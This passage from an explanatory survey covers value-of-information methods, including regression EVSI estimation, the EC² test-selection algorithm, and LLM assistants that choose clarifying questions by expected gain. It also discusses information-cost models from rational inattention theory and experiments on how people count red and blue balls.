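Strong and colleagues use regression to avoid the inner simulation. Each simulated trial is generated from known inputs, and running the model on those inputs gives a net benefit for each treatment. That net benefit equals its expected value given the trial data, plus an error that averages zero. Regressing net benefit on the data therefore estimates the posterior expected net benefit without sampling from the posterior.

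The company deciding on its launch could use this method to value ten customer interviews. It would simulate thousands of products, each with a 40% chance of success, and record each product's number of yeses and payoff from launching. The average payoff would be close to 10 for products with five yeses and close to −15.7 for those with four. These averages estimate the posterior expected payoffs and lead to the same rule as the exact calculation. As the number of simulated products grows, the estimated value approaches the exact EVSI of 12.3.

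In general, let T_k summarize the data from simulated study k, and let g_a(T_k) be the regression's prediction of the payoff of act a. With K simulated studies, the estimate is

EVSI ≈ (1/K) Σ_k max_a g_a(T_k) − max_a (1/K) Σ_k g_a(T_k).

According to *Value of Information: Sensitivity Analysis and Research Design in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, the method needs the data to be summarized in a few numbers that keep all the information relevant to the decision. In the interview example, the number of yeses is enough. Data from a trial that follows patients' survival over several years are harder to summarize.

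The same paper covers estimation under squared error, where the expected loss after the study is the variance left unexplained by the regression. The study therefore removes a share of the EVPI equal to the regression's R², the share of variance explained. This agrees with the earlier result that a normally distributed signal with correlation ρ removes ρ² of the EVPI.

*General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data* uses the regression method for survival trials, which doesn't require the data to follow a standard family of distributions. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes the R package voi, which can estimate EVPI and EVSI from a single set of simulated inputs and model results.

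Another approach keeps the nested simulation but makes it more efficient. *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods* uses this approach to estimate the value of learning some of a model's inputs exactly. Multilevel methods combine many rough inner averages with a few precise ones, and quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace random draws with evenly spread points.

### When two worthless answers are valuable together

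A decision-maker who can ask several questions might choose the most valuable one, hear the answer, and then choose again. This greedy method is quick but can fail badly.

Suppose a person can accept or decline a bet that wins 100 if two hidden, fairly tossed coins match and loses 100 if they don't. As in Gottwald and Braun's coin example, seeing one coin is worth nothing. Seeing both is worth 50, because the person can then bet only when they match. If each look is only 90% reliable, the chance of a match is 0.82 when the two looks agree, so looking at both coins is still worth 32.

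Now suppose an accurate look at either coin costs 5. For the same price, a tipster who is right 60% of the time will say whether the coins match. The tip is worth 10 by itself, so a greedy decider buys it. After that, seeing one coin is still worthless, so the decider stops, with an average net gain of 5 instead of the 40 from looking at both coins.

Looking two questions ahead solves this problem, but it fails if the bet is on whether three coins show an even number of heads, because seeing any two of the coins gives no information about the result.

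The reliable solution is to work backwards. Let W(P) be the value of having probabilities P, including the chance to ask more questions. Then

W(P) = max { max_a Σ_s P(s) V(a, s), max_q [Σ_r P(r) W(P_r) − c_q] },

where c_q is the price of question q and P_r is the posterior after answer r. The decider compares acting now with asking each question and then continuing in the best way. The trouble is the number of cases. With 20 yes-or-no questions, each may be unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no", which gives about 3.5 billion combinations.

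### Ruling out pairs of possibilities

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, proposed a greedy method that avoids the trap in the coin example. It chooses tests using a score other than the value of information. The goal is to find, as cheaply as possible, the decision that would be best given the results of every available test.

They treat noise as part of what is unknown. For instance, a medical test may give a wrong result because of some hidden fact about the patient. Each possibility in their model combines a hypothesis, such as a disease, with a hidden condition that determines all the errors. Together, the hypothesis and the hidden condition determine the result of every test. Errors in different tests can be related, and repeating a test gives the same result.

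Their algorithm, EC² (for "equivalence class edge cutting"), works as follows:

1. Work out the complete set of test results for each possibility, and the best decision given those results.
2. Draw a line between every two possibilities that lead to different decisions. The weight of the line is the product of their probabilities.
3. For each test, calculate the expected weight of the lines that its result would remove. A line disappears when the result rules out at least one of its ends.
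4. Run the test that removes the most weight per unit of cost, and repeat until no lines remain.

For the two coins, the possibilities are HH, HT, TH and TT. Four lines connect the matching pairs, HH and TT, to the mismatched pairs, HT and TH. If the first coin is heads, only HH and HT remain, so three of the four lines disappear. The first look therefore scores highly even though it has no value by itself, and the second look removes the last line.

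This score has a property called adaptive submodularity, meaning the expected gain from a test never increases as other results come in. The value of information lacks this property, since the second coin becomes valuable only after the first.

Golovin and colleagues claim that EC² has an expected cost of at most

2 ln(1/p) + 1

times the minimum, where p is the probability of the least likely combination of hypothesis and hidden condition. No fast method can do much better in general, because getting within a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is a computationally hard problem.

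By contrast, choosing tests by their immediate value can require far more tests than necessary. In one of their examples, the decider must identify one of 1,024 classes. Ten tests each read one binary digit of the class's number, but a hidden switch may have reversed every digit. An eleventh test reveals the switch. All eleven together identify the class, but none has any value as a first test. The greedy decider therefore asks "Is it class 1?", "Is it class 2?" and so on, which takes about 512 tests on average. With only one digit, this is the same puzzle as the two coins.

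### How strong is the guarantee?

The proof of EC²'s bound relied on a general theorem about greedy methods that turned out to contain an error. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives an example with four tests where the theorem implies that the greedy method is optimal, but the method costs 15% more than the best plan. A computer search found another example where it costs 30% more. These examples refute the theorem, but they don't show that EC² ever breaks its bound.

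Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, prove a weaker version of the theorem, with a factor four times as large. Their version requires the score to depend only on results already seen. EC²'s score does, so EC²'s expected cost should be at most 4(2 ln(1/p) + 1) times the minimum.

Noise makes the bound looser because it creates more possibilities, each with a smaller probability. It can also lead the algorithm to choose badly. Suppose the tipster is available again in the coin example. EC² scores the tip slightly higher than a look at either coin, 0.19 against 0.1875, because the tip helps rule out hidden conditions in which the tipster is wrong. EC² therefore buys the tip before looking at both coins, which costs 15 instead of 10 and leaves an average net gain of 35. Even a report of pure noise would score as well as the first look.

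EC² also doesn't weigh the cost of settling the decision against the benefit. If each look cost 30, it would still look at both coins, spending 60 on information worth 50. The settled decision may still be wrong. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that, with noisy tests, some chance of error may remain even after the decider has run them all.

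Golovin and colleagues tested a faster approximation, EffECXtive, on finding which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. In simulations with noisy choices, picking questions by their immediate value did worse than picking them at random. EffECXtive did best when the details of each theory were fixed. When those details were also uncertain, picking questions by mutual information did slightly better. They then asked 11 people 30 questions each and found that the theory that people maximize expected value best described seven of them.

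### Recent systems that ask by expected gain

Several papers from 2026 use the value of information to decide when to ask someone what they meant. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask for clarification when their best act has a high expected regret. This expected regret equals the EVPI. The proposal could explain when people want more information, but not which question they should ask, since the answer to a particular question may be worth much less than the EVPI.

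*Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to assistants built on language models, which often receive vague requests. The assistant estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, predicts the possible answers to each question, and calculates how much the answer would improve its choice. It then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking and asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts if no question's value exceeds the penalty.

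One test used Gemini 2.5 Flash in a guessing game where a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. The table compares the method with the best of several simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model is confident enough. Dong and colleagues tuned these rules separately for each cost.

| Cost per question | Reward, value of information | Reward, best tuned rule |
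| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost, the method did worse than asking nothing, which was the best rule. With correct probabilities, asking only when the expected gain exceeds the cost can't do worse on average than acting immediately. The negative reward therefore suggests that the model overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals.

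*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares expected gain with mutual information as ways to choose questions. Its system, REVOIR, considers only some of the possible questions. In a test with ambiguous factual queries, a language model proposed five interpretations of the request and five questions. REVOIR then simulated the user's answers and estimated how much each question would improve its response. A version that chose questions by mutual information was about as accurate but asked more questions. A rule that kept asking until entropy was low enough also asked more. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, these alternatives asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

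In a second test, the assistant planned cooking tasks for a user with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

REVOIR can also learn from corrections to its answers. If the user can easily correct a wrong answer, the correction provides the same kind of information as a reply to a question, so REVOIR asks fewer questions and answers sooner. In the query test with a smaller model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers.

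Both systems score a question by what they could do immediately after the answer, so both would assign no value to looking at the first of the two coins. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking several questions ahead. Their experiments used simulated users, and real users may answer less predictably.

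## Does an entropy measure describe what real sources find hard?

For a source that finds every state equally hard, Perevalov and Grace's answer depth is mutual information. Information theorists and economists have studied this case for decades. Their work shows the most loss an answer of a given depth can remove, and where entropy fails to measure what sources find hard.

### The least loss at a given depth

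Suppose a source can supply at most R bits of mutual information but can distribute its errors in any way. An answer matters only through the act it leads to, so we can treat it as a recommendation to choose act a. The smallest expected loss the decider can reach is then

D(R) = min Σ_s P(s) Σ_a P(a given s) L(a, s),

where the minimum covers every rule P(a given s) for which the mutual information between act and state is at most R. Shannon studied this trade-off to find out how far a message can be compressed if the receiver tolerates some distortion. Engineers call it the rate–distortion limit.

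For example, someone guesses how a fair coin fell and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. Without information, the expected loss is 0.5. H(e) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome with probability e. If an answer leaves a chance e_k of guessing wrong, it leaves H(e_k) bits of entropy. H is concave, so the average of these entropies is at most H(D), where D is the average chance of error. The coin starts with 1 bit of entropy, so the answer must supply at least 1 − H(D) bits. With 0.2 bits, D can't fall below about 0.243.

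A report that is right 75.7% of the time, whichever way a fair coin fell, supplies 0.2 bits and lowers the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.243. This reduction of just over half is the most that 0.2 bits can achieve. A source that knows the result 20% of the time, and says so when it doesn't, also supplies 0.2 bits but only lowers the loss to 0.4.

The limit is harder to find for a number between 0 and a, with every value equally likely and a loss equal to the squared error. A bound comes from the fact that a normal distribution has the most entropy for a given variance. The entropy left after an answer is then at most that of a normal distribution whose variance is the remaining loss, which gives

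D(R) ≥ a² × 2^(−2R) / (2πe).

At R = 0.53 bits, a source can remove at most about 66% of the EVPI. No source reaches this bound, because a normal distribution doesn't fit inside a limited range. The true limit, computed numerically, is about 57%.

The quasi-perfect answer to "which half?" with the same depth removes 48%. The best possible source also gives one of two answers, "lower" or "upper", but it makes most of its mistakes near the middle. If x is how far the number lies above the midpoint, the source says "upper" with probability

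1 / (1 + e^(−9.8x/a)).

The source is wrong half the time at the midpoint, 8% of the time a quarter of the range away, and less than 1% of the time at the ends. Overall it is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 10% for the quasi-perfect source, but it is still more useful because a mistake about a number near the middle causes little loss.

Perevalov and Grace's definition of an answer excludes this source if the question is "which half?", because the source's error rate varies within each half. The definition allows the source if the question asks for the exact number, because each cell then contains only one state. But a quasi-perfect answer to that question, with 1,024 possible values and a depth of 0.53, has a noise share of about 0.9 and removes only 1% of the EVPI. Two answers to the same question with the same depth can therefore remove very different shares of the EVPI, 1% for one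 and 57% for the other.

### Paying by the bit

In economics, the theory of rational inattention treats people as choosing what to learn when learning is costly. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, attribute the theory to the economist Christopher Sims, who made the cost proportional to mutual information. Matějka and McKay (2015) worked out how such a person would choose. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) builds on their result and lets the cost of information depend on how clearly someone has organized it.

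If each bit costs λ, the probability of choosing act a in state s is

P(a given s) = P(a) 2^(V(a, s)/λ) / Σ_b P(b) 2^(V(b, s)/λ),

where P(a) is the overall probability of choosing a, which also has to be the best available. The same formula gives the rate–distortion limit, with λ set so that the decider uses exactly R bits.

Suppose the company deciding on its launch can order any test it likes at 50 per bit. It should choose one that detects 86% of successes and 57% of failures. This test is worth 11.4 and supplies 0.14 bits, so it costs 7.2 and the net gain is 4.3. The 80% market test is worth more, 16, but it supplies 0.27 bits, so it would cost 13.4 and the net gain would be 2.6.

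The tailored test moves the probability of success to either 4/7 or 1/7. If the prior were different but still between these values, the company would order a test with the same two posteriors, and only how often each occurs would change. If the prior were outside this range, the company would do best to buy no test.

Another version of the theory limits information to a fixed number of bits, with no penalty for using any amount up to that limit. This is close to Perevalov and Grace's simple capacity model with constant weights, except that here the decider also chooses the pattern of errors.

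### When two states look alike

Entropy depends on the probabilities of the states but not on how similar the states are. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, illustrate the problem with a country whose GDP per person is a whole number between 20,000 and 80,000. A rough survey could establish whether it is above 50,000, but hardly any measurement could establish whether it is even. If every value is equally likely, mutual information treats equally reliable answers to the two questions as equally hard to get.

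Difficulty weights don't help here, because they have no effect on a question with equally probable cells, and both of these questions split the states almost exactly in half.

Weights make some difference when the cells are unequal, but not enough. Suppose a witness saw one of three people, each equally likely: the identical twins Ann and Beth, or an unrelated man, Carl. The witness recognizes Carl at once but can't tell the twins apart. For someone who already knows that it was one of the twins, asking which one has a difficulty of (u_A + u_B)/2. The same formula applies to the other pairs, and since no weight is negative,

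(u_A + u_B)/2 ≤ (u_A + u_C)/2 + (u_B + u_C)/2.

Telling Ann from Beth can't be harder than telling Ann from Carl and telling Beth from Carl combined. If the twins are hard to tell apart, at least one must have a high weight, which makes her hard to tell from Carl too.

The weights that suit this witness best are 1.5 for each twin and 0 for Carl. With these weights, "Was it Carl?" has a difficulty of 0.58 and "Was it Ann?" has a difficulty of 1.08. The witness can answer the question about Carl perfectly, so their capacity must be at least 0.58. Under the simple capacity model, a witness with that capacity would be wrong about Ann only 9% of the time, but the real witness must be wrong at least 33% of the time.

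Perevalov and Grace reply that their model is only the simplest one, for sources whose knowledge is "isotropic", meaning the same in every direction. The tensor they suggest for other sources, such as the color-blind botanist, might also handle similarity. But they don't give a formula for difficulty based on the tensor, so their reply only identifies the limitation.

### Charging more for fine distinctions

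Hébert and Woodford fill the gap by grouping similar states into neighborhoods, which may overlap. Their measure of uncertainty is

H_N(P) = Σ_i c_i P(N_i) H(P given N_i),

where N_i is a neighborhood, H is the entropy within it, and c_i is how hard its members are to tell apart. The cost of an answer is the expected fall in H_N. If a single neighborhood contains every state, this is mutual information again.

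In the witness example, we can put the twins in one neighborhood with c = 1 and all three people in another with c = 0.1. A perfect answer to "Was it Carl?" then costs 0.09, and a perfect answer to "Was it Ann?" costs 0.76. We can make the ratio as large as we like by lowering the second c, which makes Carl easier to recognize without making the twins easier to tell apart.

H_N is concave, so DeGroot's approach allows it as an uncertainty function. We could define a question's difficulty as the cost of a perfect answer and draw the efficient frontier as before. Perevalov and Grace's split into depth, residual difficulty and unasked difficulty would still work.

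*Modeling information acquisition* gives a related measure, nested Shannon entropy, which agrees with Hébert and Woodford's when the neighborhoods form a hierarchy, as with species within a family. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) starts from questions, as Perevalov and Grace do. One of its axioms is that, for any question, some series of yes-or-no questions provides the same information at no greater cost.

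When the states lie along a line and only adjacent ones are neighbors, Hébert and Woodford's cost approaches an average of Fisher information as the states get closer together. For an answer that is "yes" with probability p(t) in state t, the cost is proportional to

∫ π(t) p′(t)² / [p(t)(1 − p(t))] dt,

where π is the prior density and p′ is the slope of p. Sudden changes in p are expensive, and a perfect answer, which jumps from 0 to 1, has an infinite cost. "Which half?" needs one such change, and the question about alternating quarters needs three. If the changes are equally gradual, the second question costs three times as much, though both have a difficulty of 1 in Perevalov and Grace's theory.

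Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, studies how someone facing this cost would choose between two acts. If the prior is uniform and one act becomes steadily better as the state increases, the probability of choosing that act follows an S-shaped curve, unless it is best to learn nothing. Higher stakes make the curve steeper. Psychologists have long found S-shaped curves when they ask people which of two lights is brighter or which of two tones is higher.

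### What would it cost to produce the answer?

Pomatto and colleagues start from three main requirements, plus a continuity condition. Equally informative experiments must cost the same. Two independent experiments must cost the sum of their separate prices. And an experiment that works only half the time, and otherwise produces nothing, must cost half as much. The cost of a source then has to be

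C = Σ_{i,j} β_ij Σ_r P(r given i) ln [P(r given i) / P(r given j)],

where β_ij is how hard it is to rule out state j when the true state is i. The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source's answers in the two states.

For numerical states, "The Cost of Information" proposes β_ij = κ/(i − j)², so telling two values apart costs more when they are closer together. This formula follows if the difficulty of telling two values apart depends only on the distance between them, and if a measurement with a given normal error costs the same whatever values are possible. In the GDP example, the coefficients for pairs of values with different answers add up to about 22κ for "Is it above 50,000?" and 148,033κ for "Is it even?" An equally reliable answer to the second question costs more than 6,000 times as much.

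This formula treats accuracy very differently from entropy. If an answer is right with probability q in every state, its cost is proportional to

(2q − 1) ln [q/(1 − q)].

That is 1.8 at 90% accuracy, 4.5 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. A source with a finite budget could therefore never answer any question perfectly, including those on Perevalov and Grace's frontier.

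Repeated observations show the same difference. Pomatto and colleagues consider a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, with each side equally likely to be the favored one. One toss supplies 0.28 bits about which side is favored, and endless tosses supply 1 bit, which is certainty. If cost were proportional to bits, certainty would cost only 3.6 times as much as one toss. Under their formula, 100 tosses cost 100 times as much as one.

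Their cost also doesn't depend on what the asker already believes. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) argues that this makes sense when the cost is a market price or the physical cost of producing the information. Entropy-based difficulty does depend on the asker's prior, which can lead to odd predictions. Take a source with constant weights and a capacity of 0.28 that answers an evenly balanced question correctly 80% of the time. If someone who thinks "yes" has only a 5% probability asks the same question, its difficulty is 0.29, so the simple capacity model implies that the source will be wrong less than once in 1,000 answers. But a laboratory test wouldn't become more accurate because a more confident doctor ordered it. To avoid this result, the capacity would have to change with the asker.

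Pomatto and colleagues don't claim that their formula suits every source, because it describes how hard it is to generate information, whereas Sims wanted to describe how hard it is to process information that already exists. Someone reading the GDP figure in a newspaper can read the last digit as easily as the first, so entropy may be a reasonable measure for that reader. The statisticians who produced the figure would have found the last digit far harder to determine.

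The two coefficients for a pair of states, β_ij and β_ji, can also differ, so evidence that would prove a claim can be treated as far harder to obtain than equally strong evidence against it. For example, seeing one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no comparable observation proves it. With two equally likely states, mutual information would make both kinds of evidence equally hard to obtain.

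### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested several of these ideas on students in New York. In a typical question, the screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the best choice depended on how many were red. The students knew the prior probabilities. They had no time limit, so they could always have counted the balls, but most didn't. Their mistakes show how much effort they thought the answer was worth.

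One experiment tested whether people change how closely they look. There were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. The 28 participants could take 50 points for certain or choose a second option, which paid less than 50 if there were 49 red balls and slightly more than 50 if there were 51. Points gave a chance of winning a cash prize. Some rounds added a third option that paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51, which made looking worthwhile. When there were 51 red balls, adding the third option raised the share choosing the second from 28% to 56%, even though the second option's payoffs were the same. Someone who received the same noisy signal with or without the third option could not have become more likely to choose the second.

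In another experiment, 52 people had to say whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Perevalov and Grace's formula gives a difficulty of 1 at every reward, but these accuracies correspond to depths of 0.09 and 0.19 bits. Depth therefore depended on the stakes as well as the question. This is a problem for assuming a fixed capacity if the source is a person who decides how hard to try, but not if it is a measuring instrument.

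A model in which difficulty is proportional to bits of information correctly predicts that people respond to rewards, but it greatly overstates how much. With two equally likely states, the odds of being right should be 2^(reward/λ). At 5 points, the odds were about 2 to 1. At 95 points, a reward 19 times as large, they should have been about 2^19, or more than 500,000 to 1, but they were 3 to 1.

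Averaging over people with different costs could produce some of this gap, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. In 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the theory predicts 66 times and significantly faster 8 times. But 81% of the participants showed no significant violation of the more general theory, which allows any cost of information. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) proposes a family of costs under which attention can respond more or less strongly to incentives.

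A third experiment, with 54 people, changed the prior. There were 47 or 53 red balls, and a correct answer paid $10. The last column of the table converts the average choices into bits.

| Probability of the likelier state | Difficulty | Right without looking | Actually right | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 | 50% | 74% | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 60% | 78% | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 75% | 83% | 0.17 |
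| 0.85 | 0.61 | 85% | 85% | 0.09 |

A source model with a capacity of about 0.2 would fit these depths fairly well. But people also had less to gain from looking when one state was much more likely, so differences in effort could explain the same pattern. At a prior of 0.85, they did no better on average than if they had ignored the screen.

The experiment also tested the prediction that posteriors stay fixed as the prior changes, as in the launch example, and the results were mixed. Among people whose choices at even odds implied that they should have stopped looking, only about 30% always chose the more likely state. Among those who should have kept looking, the posteriors before and after the change differed significantly in only one of six comparisons.

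The last experiment tested whether similar states are harder to tell apart. The number of red balls was near 50, with between 8 and 20 equally likely values, and 23 people earned $10 for choosing correctly between the lower and upper halves of the range. The reward was the same throughout each half, so if difficulty were proportional to the bits of information gained, accuracy would be the same with 51 red balls as with 60. Instead, each ball further from 50 raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

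These results also conflict with Perevalov and Grace's definition of an answer, which requires the same error rate for every state in a cell even if the states near 50 have a high difficulty weight.

Dean and Neligh fitted several cost functions to their data. The best-fitting ones combined Hébert and Woodford's neighborhoods with a more flexible response to incentives, using either a generalized entropy or a nonlinear function of mutual information. In the published version, Dean and Neligh (2023) also find that both changes are needed to fit the data.
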